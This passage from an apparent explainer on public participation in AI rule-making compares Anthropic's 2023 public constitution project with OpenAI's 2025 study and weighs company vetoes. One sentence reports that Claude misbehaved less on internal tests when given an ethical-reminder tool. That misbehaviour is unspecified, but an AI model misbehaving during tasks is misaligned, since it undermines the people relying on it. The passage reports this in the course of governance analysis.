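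Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One discussion, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved much less on several internal tests when it had the tool, though the pause to reflect may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic hopes the discussions might inform Claude's constitution.

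Anthropic has also asked far more people about AI in general. It reports using an AI interviewer to interview 81,000 Claude users around the world, and surveying Americans, who largely agreed across party lines that AI companies should be accountable. Anthropic learns from these projects what people hope for and fear, but the 2023 participants had more direct influence over a model because they wrote rules and voted on them.

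### Who set the menu and who had the veto?

The table compares the two main attempts to let the public shape a model's rules.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | Researchers began the list and participants added to it | Researchers, using requests and answers written by AI |
| Who could take part? | US adults who had heard of generative AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
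| Who decided what to keep? | Researchers, partly with a voting formula | OpenAI's staff |
| Did participants check the final text? | Huang and colleagues report no such check | No |
| What did the result affect? | A research model, and later one principle for Claude | The specification for OpenAI's models |

Anthropic gave the public more control than OpenAI did, but over a model that the public didn't use, whereas OpenAI's rules affect hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI left out most of the world by requiring English. Some of these people are also unlikely to be customers, so consultation and the market both miss them.

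OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the final decision. Its staff know about safety policies and product changes that participants don't, and they can consider whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions. They also have to think about misuse across the platform. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in its order of authority. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their sample represented the American public as a whole, and a group that can't represent the public has a weak claim to bind a company.

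These are good reasons for a veto over rules that prevent serious harm. They are less convincing for rules about tone, bluntness or whether a model should volunteer an opinion, because a bad decision there is easy to reverse and mainly affects the person using the model. The Swiss residents who approved Apertus's charter had no power over such rules either, even though a public institution built the model.

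Funders of village programmes also decided which kinds of project were allowed, and Indonesian voters could only pick from a list others had drawn up. But the funders did pay for the villages' winning projects. Participants in OpenAI's study had no assurance that anything they chose would be adopted. OpenAI could let a public vote decide some of the defaults that users can already override, and keep its veto over the rest.
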